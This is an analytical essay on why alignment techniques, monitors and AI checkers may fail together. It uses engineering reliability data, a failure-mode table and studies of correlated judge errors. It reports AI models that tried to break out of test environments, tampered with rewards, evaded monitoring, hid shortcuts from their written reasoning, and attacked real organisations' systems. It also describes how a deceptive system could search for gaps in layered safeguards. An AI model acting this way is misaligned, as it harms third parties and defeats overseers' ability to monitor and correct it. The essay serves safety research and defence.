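The nuclear alpha factors describe large numbers of similar pumps and valves that plants start and test repeatedly and have been repairing for decades. When two breakers failed at Salem, the NRC changed the rules for other plants too, and later records don't include the failures that this prevented. Analysts now leave out the years before 1997, when common-cause events were much more frequent. An α2 of 2% therefore applies to a mature industry. Nobody has had decades to find the weaknesses that alignment techniques share, and if the first joint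 failure is a catastrophe, there may be no chance to learn from it.

Oil companies estimated beta factors for their equipment partly from nuclear data. The equipment was not very different, but the actual values turned out to be two to four times as high. Borrowed figures could be even less accurate for alignment techniques, which have far less in common with pumps than offshore valves do.

Pumps and training methods also fail for different reasons. A pump can break because a part wears out, and its backup will probably wear out at a different time. A training method doesn't wear out, but if it depends on a false assumption, it can fail every time the assumption matters, and so can any other method that depends on the same assumption. Ariane 5's inertial reference units failed in this way, so design faults are a closer analogy for failures of training methods than worn parts are.

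Nuclear analysts make a similar distinction for digital equipment. When one digital system controls several machines, Ma and colleagues recommend modeling the links explicitly instead of relying on alpha factors from hardware. For alignment, that would mean writing down which assumptions and training data each technique depends on before estimating a beta factor.

Even the programming experiments may be too optimistic a guide to alignment. The test cases were random, so the mistake about circles mattered in only 419 of a million. A capable AI system trying to get past its safeguards could look for such cases. The researchers also had a reference program that could identify every wrong answer. No such reference exists for the goals of a system more capable than its developers, and a joint failure might look like success, as it did for three days at Salem.

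The engineering figures may overstate how much dependence matters for today's alignment techniques, because shared causes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose two techniques each fail 30% of the time and share 15% of their failures, roughly the share in the oil and gas data. They would fail together 11% of the time, compared with 9% if they were independent, so a funder who ignored the shared cause would make only a small mistake. But techniques that rely on the same human judgement or training data could share far more than 15% of their failures, and then the mistake would be large even at today's failure rates.

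## Why alignment techniques may fail together

Alignment techniques have no failure records like those for pumps and valves, because nobody has built the systems that most of these techniques are meant for. Dung and Mai therefore used how each of seven techniques works to judge which of seven general conditions, or failure modes, could make it fail. Two techniques that share a failure mode might fail together.

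### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Some failure modes, such as gullible judges in a debate, are specific to one technique. Dung and Mai concentrated on conditions that could affect techniques built in quite different ways:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax.
- Capabilities become extreme, or rise in sudden jumps.
- Deception emerges early in training, so that a system pretends to share people's goals until they can no longer stop it.
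- AI systems collude against the people who use some of them to train or monitor others.
- Emergent misalignment occurs, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. In the original experiments the narrow task was writing insecure code.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Systems generalize dangerously from alignment training, for instance by behaving well only in situations that resemble it.

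In this table, "yes" means that the condition is a failure mode of the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to judge | Dangerous generalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
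| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback avoids collusion because the training signal comes directly from people, and no small group of them has much influence. With AI feedback, a model does the judging instead, and it could collude with the model being trained. Weak-to-strong generalization has the same problem. It also requires each generation of systems to be good enough to supervise the next, which a sudden jump in capability could prevent.

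Debate can expose a deceptive system, because its opponent gains by pointing out the deception. But the human judge might not be able to follow debaters far more capable than people. Representation engineering works on a model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge the model's answers. However, developers apply it after the model has acquired its abilities, and by then a deceptive model might be able to mislead them. Scientist AI avoids deception if it has no goals that deception would serve. But it would probably be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so developers might not use it.

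### Counting the overlaps

Of the 49 entries, 27 are "yes", 19 are "no" and three are "unclear". AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows, with all five of human feedback's failure modes plus collusion. A developer who adds either one to human feedback therefore gets no technique that avoids any of those five. Debate shares four of them, representation engineering two, iterated amplification one and Scientist AI none.

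Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization could all fail under any of five conditions. Adding representation engineering leaves two of these conditions, early deception and dangerous generalization. Adding debate as well leaves only dangerous generalization, the one failure mode that debate and representation engineering share.

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques whose failures overlap least with those of others, even if other techniques fail less often. They suggest public money for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because companies that fear falling behind are unlikely to accept such a high safety tax. They find Scientist AI the more tractable of the two, since it doesn't depend on human annotations and has no obvious ceiling on its performance. Companies already have the infrastructure to test whether debate, with representation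 engineering added, can become part of ordinary training.

They also recommend research on how systems generalize from alignment training, which is a problem for six of the seven techniques, and political action to make developers more willing to make sacrifices for safety. If the available techniques turn out to fail together, they think developers should proceed more cautiously with systems that could cause a catastrophe.

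### How much the table can support

A "yes" in the table means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so the number of shared failure modes is a poor guide to how often two techniques fail together. Suppose one pair of techniques shares a single failure mode that arises 20% of the time, and another pair shares five that each arise 1% of the time, never together. If each technique fails in half of the cases where a shared failure mode arises, independently of the other technique, the first pair fails together 5% of the time and the second 1.25%. The first pair fails together four times as often, although it shares fewer failure modes.

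Two techniques can also fail together if they have different failure modes that tend to arise at the same time. Scientist AI fails when developers won't accept the safety tax, and human feedback may fail when capabilities become extreme. A race between companies could plausibly produce both conditions. If each condition arises 20% of the time and always makes its technique fail, the two techniques fail together 4% of the time when the conditions are independent. If developers reject the safety tax in 80% of the cases where capabilities become extreme, the figure is 16%. The table shows no definite overlap between the two techniques in either case.

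Dung and Mai also chose the list of failure modes, which they say isn't exhaustive. The condition "extreme or sudden capability" combines two problems. They explain that human feedback fails when systems far exceed human skill, but that the speed of progress isn't especially relevant to it. AI feedback isn't obviously vulnerable to very capable systems, but it could fail if one generation were suddenly much better than the last. If the table had separate columns for the two problems, human feedback and AI feedback would share four failure modes instead of five.

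The table is also inconsistent with the text. It shows iterated amplification escaping both early deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write that the AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They later name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that may escape early deception, so the table probably contains a mistake. If both entries were changed to "yes", iterated amplification would have four failure modes instead of two, and would share three with AI feedback instead of one.

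The paper also has two smaller discrepancies. The text concludes that extreme or sudden capability is a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table lists this as "unclear". One passage implies that representation engineering avoids dangerous generalization, but the table and the main discussion count dangerous generalization as one of its key weaknesses. The version Dung and Mai published in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in July 2026 has the same table and discrepancies.

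Dung and Mai analyse only techniques that make a system safe through its training or design. They leave out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which they call promising parts of a defence in depth because they are so different. A barrier outside the model could still hold when all seven techniques have failed, but this isn't guaranteed, since a monitor may depend on the same data or assumptions as the training.

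None of these problems affects the finding that human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are closely related. That finding is based on how the techniques work and would hold under most reasonable changes to the table. The case for Scientist AI and iterated amplification is weaker, because nobody has trained a leading system with either, and untested techniques tend to have undiscovered failure modes.

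### What the techniques have in common

A funder who wants to reduce joint failures needs to know the coupling factors, which make techniques fail together, as well as the failure modes. The most obvious coupling factor is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap between human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization to the fact that all three adjust an already pretrained model.

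This is an inference about future systems, but it has some experimental support. Dung and Mai cite work that traced emergent misalignment to internal patterns associated with "evil" personas, which models pick up in pretraining. They also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Human feedback, training on good examples and training on deliberately difficult inputs didn't remove it, even in combination. The experiment shows that several training methods can fail on the same problem, but it doesn't show how often such problems arise, because the researchers created this one deliberately.

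Shared feedback is the second coupling factor. If the same people rate outputs for human feedback and judge debates, their blind spots affect both techniques. If they also write the principles for AI feedback, any principle they forget will be missing from that feedback. This too is an inference. Separately, researchers have begun to directly measure how often AI checkers make the same mistakes.

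Companies have already observed problems that spread through shared training software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs accidentally trained on its Claude models' written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its actual reasoning. It traced the accident to several configuration mistakes in the software that runs its training environments, which are automatically scored tasks that a model practises on. It froze changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including ways to earn a high score without doing the task.

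Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, to see what such faults can do. In simulated tests, the model attempted to break out of its test environment, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The model from before this training and several public Claude models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The flawed training had therefore weakened one barrier, the model's own good behaviour, and led the model to attack the others. Because another AI model simulated all the responses to the tested model's actions, the experiment can't show whether real containment or monitoring would have failed.

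Tests are a coupling factor when developers use the same ones to improve several alignment techniques. Anthropic has acknowledged that it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. Models from different generations went through testing with this gap, and four of them later misbehaved in exercises that were falsely described as isolated. The gap was observed, but the claim that such a gap would leave the same weakness in several techniques is an inference.

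If the same AI models help to design several techniques, a mistake the models tend to make could end up in every technique. This is the least certain of the coupling factors. The nearest evidence is the programming experiment by Ron and colleagues, in which separate AI tools wrote programs with the same mistake about circles. Safety teams already use models to check other models from the same developer. For example, when Anthropic searched for further incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. An earlier search by AI agents had missed one of the four incidents, but nothing indicates that the agents missed it because they shared a blind spot with the misbehaving model.

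### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Two cases from 2026 look like common-cause failures in AI development, though the facts only partly fit that interpretation.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The monitor gives the developer a second barrier, because it may still detect shortcuts that training failed to prevent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

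Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), includes measurements from this run. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

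If those features are a good measure of how often the model cheated, it took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied entirely on the written reasoning would therefore have missed about four times as many shortcuts, even if it interpreted that reasoning correctly.

On the common-cause reading, one mistake weakened both the training and the monitor. The evidence that it weakened the monitor is much stronger. In a comparable run without the misplaced penalty, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused their decline in this run. The passage gives no such comparison for the cheating itself, which might have increased anyway as the model got better at earning rewards. The run was also small and not part of any production model. It shows most clearly that a training decision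 can disable a barrier that appears separate from training.

### A test environment that was not isolated

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. According to its instructions, each model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, as is standard in such tests.

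Several protections depended on the assumption that the environment was isolated. Isolation was supposed to contain whatever the model did, so switching off the other safeguards seemed acceptable. The claim of isolation also gave the model a reason to treat real targets as simulated, which could have made it less cautious. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

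The same false assumption could have misled a monitor. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Anthropic later ran new monitors on the records. One type, which reads a model's reasoning, missed this incident but caught the others it was tested on. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

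But the false assumption can't explain everything. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and added clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

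In a separate set of tests, by contrast, the UK AI Security Institute had enabled internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Its caution was evidently weak even without a configuration mistake. The four incidents with the false claim of isolation therefore seem to be partly a common-cause failure and partly one broken barrier exposing another that was already weak.

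The false assumption may matter more for newer models. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If their caution depends on that judgement, a convincing but false claim that they are isolated could remove it just as containment fails.

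The classifiers that accompany Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers in one of Anthropic's coding products would have blocked two. Anthropic checked this afterwards, on incidents it already understood, so the result doesn't show how often these classifiers would miss new ones. It is still some evidence that diverse safeguards help, because classifiers designed to recognise dangerous activity would have blocked an incident in which a monitor had accepted the model's explanation.

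### A system that looks for the gaps

All the calculations so far treat failures as chance events. A capable system that only pretended to share its developers' goals might instead look for a situation in which every barrier fails. In engineers' terms, its goals would be the root cause, and its contact with all the barriers would be the coupling factor.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of case, all equally common. Each of two barriers fails on 100 of them, and both fail on exactly one. The failures would look independent in random testing, because each barrier fails 1% of the time and both fail together 0.01% of the time. But a system that knew which case defeats both barriers could cause a joint failure at any time by choosing that case. In Littlewood and Miller's model, the probability of joint failure is the average over all cases of θA × θB, the product of the two barriers' failure probabilities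 on each case. If a system can choose the case, the risk depends instead on the largest value of θA × θB, which can be high even when the average is low.

A third barrier is useful against such an opponent only if it holds in the case the opponent would choose. Some critics of defence in depth go further and argue that many weak barriers give almost no protection here. No number of consumer firewalls would stop a government agency that knows of flaws nobody else has found. Suppose three barriers have strengths of 3, 4 and 5 on some scale, and the opponent can defeat anything below 6. Adding ten more barriers of strength 5 wouldn't stop the opponent, but strengthening one barrier to 7 would. This is a pure version of Varian's best-shot case, and it favours spending the whole budget on one barrier. More layers also make a system more complicated, so it is harder to reason about as a whole and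 mistakes are easier to overlook.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, has applied the "security mindset" from computer security to this problem. In a 2017 dialogue, he contrasted it with ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and adding a defence against each one. Someone with a security mindset tries to reduce the number of assumptions that safety depends on. For example, an ordinarily paranoid designer might encrypt the file that holds everyone's passwords. A better design stores only scrambled versions of the passwords that are very hard to reverse, so safety depends much less on keeping the file secret. For AI, Yudkowsky wants systems that don't look for ways around their safeguards, since otherwise developers have to hope that they don't find any.

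This is a serious objection to adding more barriers of the same kind, but the example with strengths assumes that a single scale determines which barriers an opponent can defeat. If one barrier requires persuading a careful reviewer and another requires breaking strong encryption, a system could be capable of passing one but not the other. Using different kinds of barriers can therefore help even against an opponent that searches for a way through. Relying on a single strong barrier is also risky because the argument that it is strong may contain an error, and there would be no other barrier to stop a system that got past it.

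The evidence that current systems behave like such an opponent is mixed. In the four incidents it assessed, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The model it deliberately trained in flawed environments did try to get around monitoring, but it did so to score well on tasks. A system can search for gaps without long-term plans of its own if finding one gets it what it was trained to seek.

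### What could stop the search

The opponent in the 10,000-case example knows where both barriers fail. A real system might not know which barriers it faces, and finding out could be risky. Suppose it tries the 10,000 kinds of case in random order, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting somebody who then stops it. It has about a 1% chance of reaching the case where both barriers fail before being stopped. If it can first narrow the search to 100 cases that include the right one, its chance rises to 63%.

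The strength of this reply therefore depends on how much a system can work out without trying anything. Developers publish papers about their safeguards, and models learn from published text. Keeping the details secret would make the system's search harder, but it would also make it harder for outside researchers to find shared weaknesses first. The reply also requires somebody to respond to the alerts. If developers only block each failed attempt and let the system continue, it will eventually try every case.

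Another reply, also used to argue for stacking imperfect techniques, is that limiting a system's abilities, access or time also limits its search. This applies best to moderately capable systems. As systems improve, the same limits reduce performance more, which raises the safety tax, and they may restrict the search less than developers expect.

The third reply is that some barriers act before there is any opponent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training produces a system that searches for gaps. Three monitors fail together 0.1% of the time with an ordinary system and 50% of the time with a searching one. The overall risk is

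0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the searching system. Adding a fourth monitor would reduce the risk to 4.0% if it removed 90% of the remaining failures with an ordinary system but only 20% of those with a searching one. Halving the chance that training produces a searching system would instead reduce the risk to 2.6%.

Developers can sometimes act this early. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was learning to fool its reward system, such as by writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a version that hadn't yet learned the behaviour. Monitoring worked here because the model wasn't hiding what it did.

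Whether this is possible with deception depends on when deception begins. Human feedback, AI feedback and representation engineering come too late to prevent deception that emerges during pretraining, and the system might mislead the people who apply them. This is why the early deception column in Dung and Mai's table is so important. Scientist AI is the only one of the seven techniques that aims to remove the goals behind deception altogether, while debate could at best expose existing deception.

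## Measured overlap in the errors of AI checkers

In AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, one model supervises another, and many monitors are language models. A checker doesn't help when it makes the same mistake as the model it checks, because the two agree and nobody looks further. Researchers can measure how often today's models make the same mistakes by giving them the same questions and comparing their answers with an answer key.

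### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. The models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% of the time on the second. If they had picked their wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 12.7% of the time on the first set and a third of the time on the second.

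When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the judge got marks that were too high, because the judge marked the wrong answers it shared with them as correct.

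This measure covers only questions that both models get wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader one, called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time, CAPA is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. On questions with more options, two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence.

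Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

The same study found that when nine models marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

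The other effect concerned weak-to-strong generalization. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the strong model gained more from a weak supervisor's labels when the two made different mistakes. Correcting for the accuracy gap between the two models weakened the correlation between similarity and gain from −0.85 to −0.35, so similarity may explain much less of the variation than the first figure suggests. Goel and colleagues say they haven't shown causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without harming its abilities.

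### Stronger models since then

Later work supports the finding that better models share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave several groups of models the same 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for AI judges, and asked which response in each pair was better.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
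| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

The last three models come from three different companies, and pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. On a second test, about the safety of responses, their accuracy fell to 71%, not far above the small models' 65%. Their error correlation was still 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the small models, so accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference in correlation. Hossain and colleagues also trained three small models further on preference data, which slightly lowered those models' error correlation. The researchers did not identify what makes the errors of leading models so similar.

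A higher correlation doesn't mean more joint failures, though. Putting the RewardBench figures into the formula for two checkers gives these estimates:

| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 6% |
| One leading and one small model | 3.6% | 35% |
| Two small models | 16% | 36% |

The two small models are the least correlated of the groups in the first table, but they fail together most often because they make so many mistakes. The mixed pair does best because leading and small models had an error correlation of only 0.07. (That average includes the Gemini models, so the middle row is approximate.) A small model that is wrong a third of the time can therefore be a better second checker than another leading model, which is the funder's argument for a weak technique that fails in different places. The drawback is that somebody would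 have to settle disagreements in about a third of all cases, and the leading model would have been right in most of those.

A mixed panel's advantage may disappear when no one settles disputes. A majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 models. On the safety test, the mixed panel scored higher, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

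A checker can be a fixed rule instead of a language model. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that the dangerous actions missed by a fixed rule and a model judge overlapped far less than those missed by two model judges.

### Nine judges and two votes

Developers often try to make up for unreliable judges by using more of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority's label counted as correct.

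The average error correlation between judges was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. For nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. However many judges a developer adds, the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten people would have provided 5.8 effective votes on the same task.

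A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families left 1.93 effective votes, fewer than before, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

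Effective votes measure how well a panel performs when its votes are averaged or the majority decides. When the judges serve as barriers, a single objection is enough to prompt an investigation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so a developer who investigated every objection would still miss 5.1%. Two independent judges of the same average quality would miss 10.5%, and three would miss 3.4%. The nine judges were therefore worth between two and three independent ones as barriers too.

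A large panel is needed to show whether such a failure rate has a floor. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the leading models of the time to small ones. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proved that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine how often all of them fail. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But the result fits a pattern in which every model fails on the same few problems, and a 68th model of the same kind probably wouldn't solve them either.

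### Different families or better checkers

An obvious precaution is to use a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open-weight models from five families. The largest had more than 200 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true. Some claims concerned simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and others concerned common misconceptions, short passages or film reviews. The main measure was joint acceptance, which is how often two models both accepted a false claim.

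The researchers read each model's verdict from its text output, using the probability it gave to answering "yes". They also read it from the model's internal activity, using a probe, which is a simple classifier they trained to tell true claims from false ones. A probe could in principle find differences between models that give the same answer for different reasons.

With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the rate of joint acceptance, where both checkers accept a false claim, hardly differed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, yet joint acceptance was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

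Part of the explanation is that two of the families contained only one model each. These two models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, joint acceptance with the first type of probe was still 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, while with the second it was 8.4% for both. When Gorbett and colleagues also restricted the comparison to models of similar size, they found no reliable difference with either probe. Joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

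Reading internal activity did reduce joint acceptance. The correlation formula splits the rate into the part that would occur if errors were independent and the part that correlation adds. These are the results for the first type of probe, as percentages of false claims:

| Source of the verdicts | Part expected under independence | Part added by correlation | Joint acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
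| Text output | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Internal activity | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the improvement is in the first part, so the probes helped by being more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than those of the text outputs, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. To make it fairer, Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the text outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did. Without this adjustment, two text outputs jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims, because the models said yes too often.

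An example with round numbers shows why accuracy did more than diversity. Take two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims:

| First checker accepts | Second checker accepts | Error correlation | Both accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

Making a checker more accurate can prevent more joint failures than choosing one from a different family. Choosing a checker from a different family lowers the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and removes about a sixth of the joint failures, while halving one checker's error rate removes more than a third. To match that through diversity alone, the developer would have to lower the correlation to about 0.15.

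Whether greater accuracy or greater diversity helps more depends on how good the checkers already are. If each accepts only 1% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 0.37% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 0.27%, and halving one checker's error rate reduces it to 0.26%. Diversity helps almost as much as accuracy here because nearly all the remaining joint failures come from the correlation. For checkers as unreliable as those in these experiments, improving accuracy is usually the better choice, unless the alternative checker is as different as the small models were from the leading ones.

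### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A developer who needs a checker usually has no answer key, so Gorbett and colleagues looked for shared errors they could detect without one. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must share an error.

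On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two text outputs both accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. They can't reveal the rest, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one give the same pattern of verdicts as two models that are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no count of unlabelled verdicts can distinguish these cases without further assumptions.

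They also trained a detector to pick out false claims that two probes had both accepted. It worked fairly well on the kind of data it had learned from, but much less well on new datasets. Reading both models' internal activity worked no better than reading one model's. The best method was a more accurate truth probe, which again favours accuracy.

### Bad labels and hard questions

Some of the measured overlap may come from errors in the tests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared 5,984 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions that HELM includes, with an earlier review of the answer key, which had marked 6.25% of them as faulty. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake.

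Wrong answers in an answer key could make models' errors seem more correlated as the models improve, even if the real correlation hasn't changed. Suppose 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, and two models get marked down on all of those questions but make independent mistakes on the others. If they make real mistakes on 30% of the other questions, their error correlation appears to be 0.12. If they improve until they make real mistakes on only 2% of them, it appears to be 0.75, although their real mistakes are still independent.

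Bad labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 small models that estimated quantities, and removing the questions with suspicious answers made little difference. Errors are also correlated on forecasting questions, where events determine the correct answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 such questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human range comes from other research, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. For the most accurate models, nobody has established how much of the correlation is due to bad labels.

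Question difficulty is harder to deal with than bad labels. Two checkers may fail on the same question because it is hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because they learned the same misconception from the same text. Either cause can produce the same joint failure rate, but the remedies differ. New training data might remove a shared misconception, while a question that is hard for every language model may need a more capable checker or a different kind of check.

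Estimates of how much difficulty matters vary widely. Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges on the main task. Hossain and colleagues found that correcting for difficulty barely changed the correlation between leading models on RewardBench. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures to difficulty.

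These studies define difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among people, Hossain and colleagues used the mistakes of small models, and Yang used the mistakes of other checkers. A question that divides people may not be hard for a model, so Kohli's method can miss what is difficult for models. Yang's method can count too much as difficulty, because it would include a misconception that all the checkers share. No way of scoring questions after the fact seems likely to separate difficulty cleanly from shared misconceptions.

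### From test questions to catastrophes

All of these are ordinary errors on questions with known answers, and none of the experiments measured a failure that could have led to a catastrophe. In most of them nobody was trying to deceive the checkers, so the averages would understate the risk from a system that looks for gaps in the checks. Gorbett and colleagues also point out that their models judged fixed claims. Errors may be more strongly correlated when a model checks another model's writing.

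The results apply most directly to techniques that use language models as judges, where they support Dung and Mai's view that AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are closely related. They don't give the correlation between debate and human feedback, because two language models that answer the same question are much more alike than two alignment techniques need to be.

The method may carry over better than the numbers. Goel and colleagues suggest that grant-makers could apply several safety techniques to models and measure how similar the resulting models are, to find out whether different research bets are really different. They give the example of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that the two function in much the same way. A funder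 who had paid for both as separate barriers would have got less protection than expected.

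## Dividing resources when barriers can fail together

Suppose a developer has n barriers, and one shared cause can defeat all of them. The shared cause arises with probability γ. When it doesn't arise, barrier i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. Then

joint failure = γ + (1 − γ)P, where P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

P is the chance that every barrier fails for reasons of its own. A funder can lower it by strengthening a barrier or by adding another one of the same kind, but neither helps when the shared cause arises. For that, the funder has to make the shared cause rarer or pay for an outside barrier, meaning one that the shared cause can't reach. These are the amounts of risk that each purchase removes:

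| Purchase | Reduction in joint failure |
| --- | --- |
| Cut one barrier's own failures by a fraction f | f(1 − γ)P |
| Add an exposed barrier that otherwise fails with probability p | (1 − p)(1 − γ)P |
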